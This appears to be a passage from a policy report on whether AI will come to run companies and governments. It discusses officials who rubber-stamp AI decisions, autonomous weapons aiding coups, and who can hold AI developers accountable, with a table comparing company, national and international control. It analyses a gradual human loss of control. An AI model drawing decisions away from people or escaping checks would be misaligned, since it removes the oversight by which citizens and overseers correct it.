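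Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on long-term strategy, says there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will inevitably take over the running of companies and governments. Speaking for himself, he rejects this view and argues that people who held it five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. But he accepts that he could be wrong. He told an audience at Harvard that if companies run by AI began to outperform those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go.

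Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is sensible but will be hard to apply. Anyone can count car crashes, but people disagree about what makes a budget fair, so no safety record could settle whether AI should write one. Completing enough tasks can also amount to governing. If an official has to approve 400 AI recommendations about welfare claims in an eight-hour day, that leaves 72 seconds for each, and the AI is in effect making the decisions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, fears that within five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening. *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026) similarly warns that key decisions across society could soon pass from people to machines.

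Competition makes this more likely. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, which is what Amodei had in mind when he spoke of autonomous weapons. But an army of autonomous weapons is also what a coup leader would most want. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would also depend less on its citizens' work, and might feel less need to listen to them.

### Who answers to whom

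**Table 14. Accountability under three kinds of control**

| | Company | National government | Agreement between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Executives and directors | Political leaders and officials | Member governments, above all the strongest |
| Who can overrule or remove them | Shareholders with enough votes, courts and governments | Voters, legislators and courts in a democracy; senior party leaders in China | Other members, by voting, objecting or leaving |
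| Who has little say | Most people the AI affects | People in other countries | Small countries and citizens of dictatorships |
| How the checks could fail | Founders control the votes, or AI replaces staff who might object | Leaders use secrecy, emergency powers or loyal AI forces | The strongest members exempt themselves |

OpenAI has shown how weak a company's formal checks can be. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had more power than the directors because the company couldn't work without them. If AI took over most of their work, they would lose that power, whether they wanted to use it to support a chief executive or to oppose one.

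A democratic government answers to far more people than a company board does and can force companies to obey it, so it is better placed to make final decisions. It also has an army, which makes abuse of its power more dangerous. This favours leaving AI development to several companies and giving the government power to stop them, with courts and legislators able to see how it uses that power. A single national project would end the race inside the country but remove some of those checks.

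The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people. If only their governments ran an agreement, the other four-fifths would have no say over a risk that everyone shares. Giving every country an equal say could make decisions too slow, and would still leave people in dictatorships unrepresented. The two powers could keep joint control of urgent enforcement while a wider group of countries set the conditions for ending a halt, appointed some of the inspectors and received their reports.
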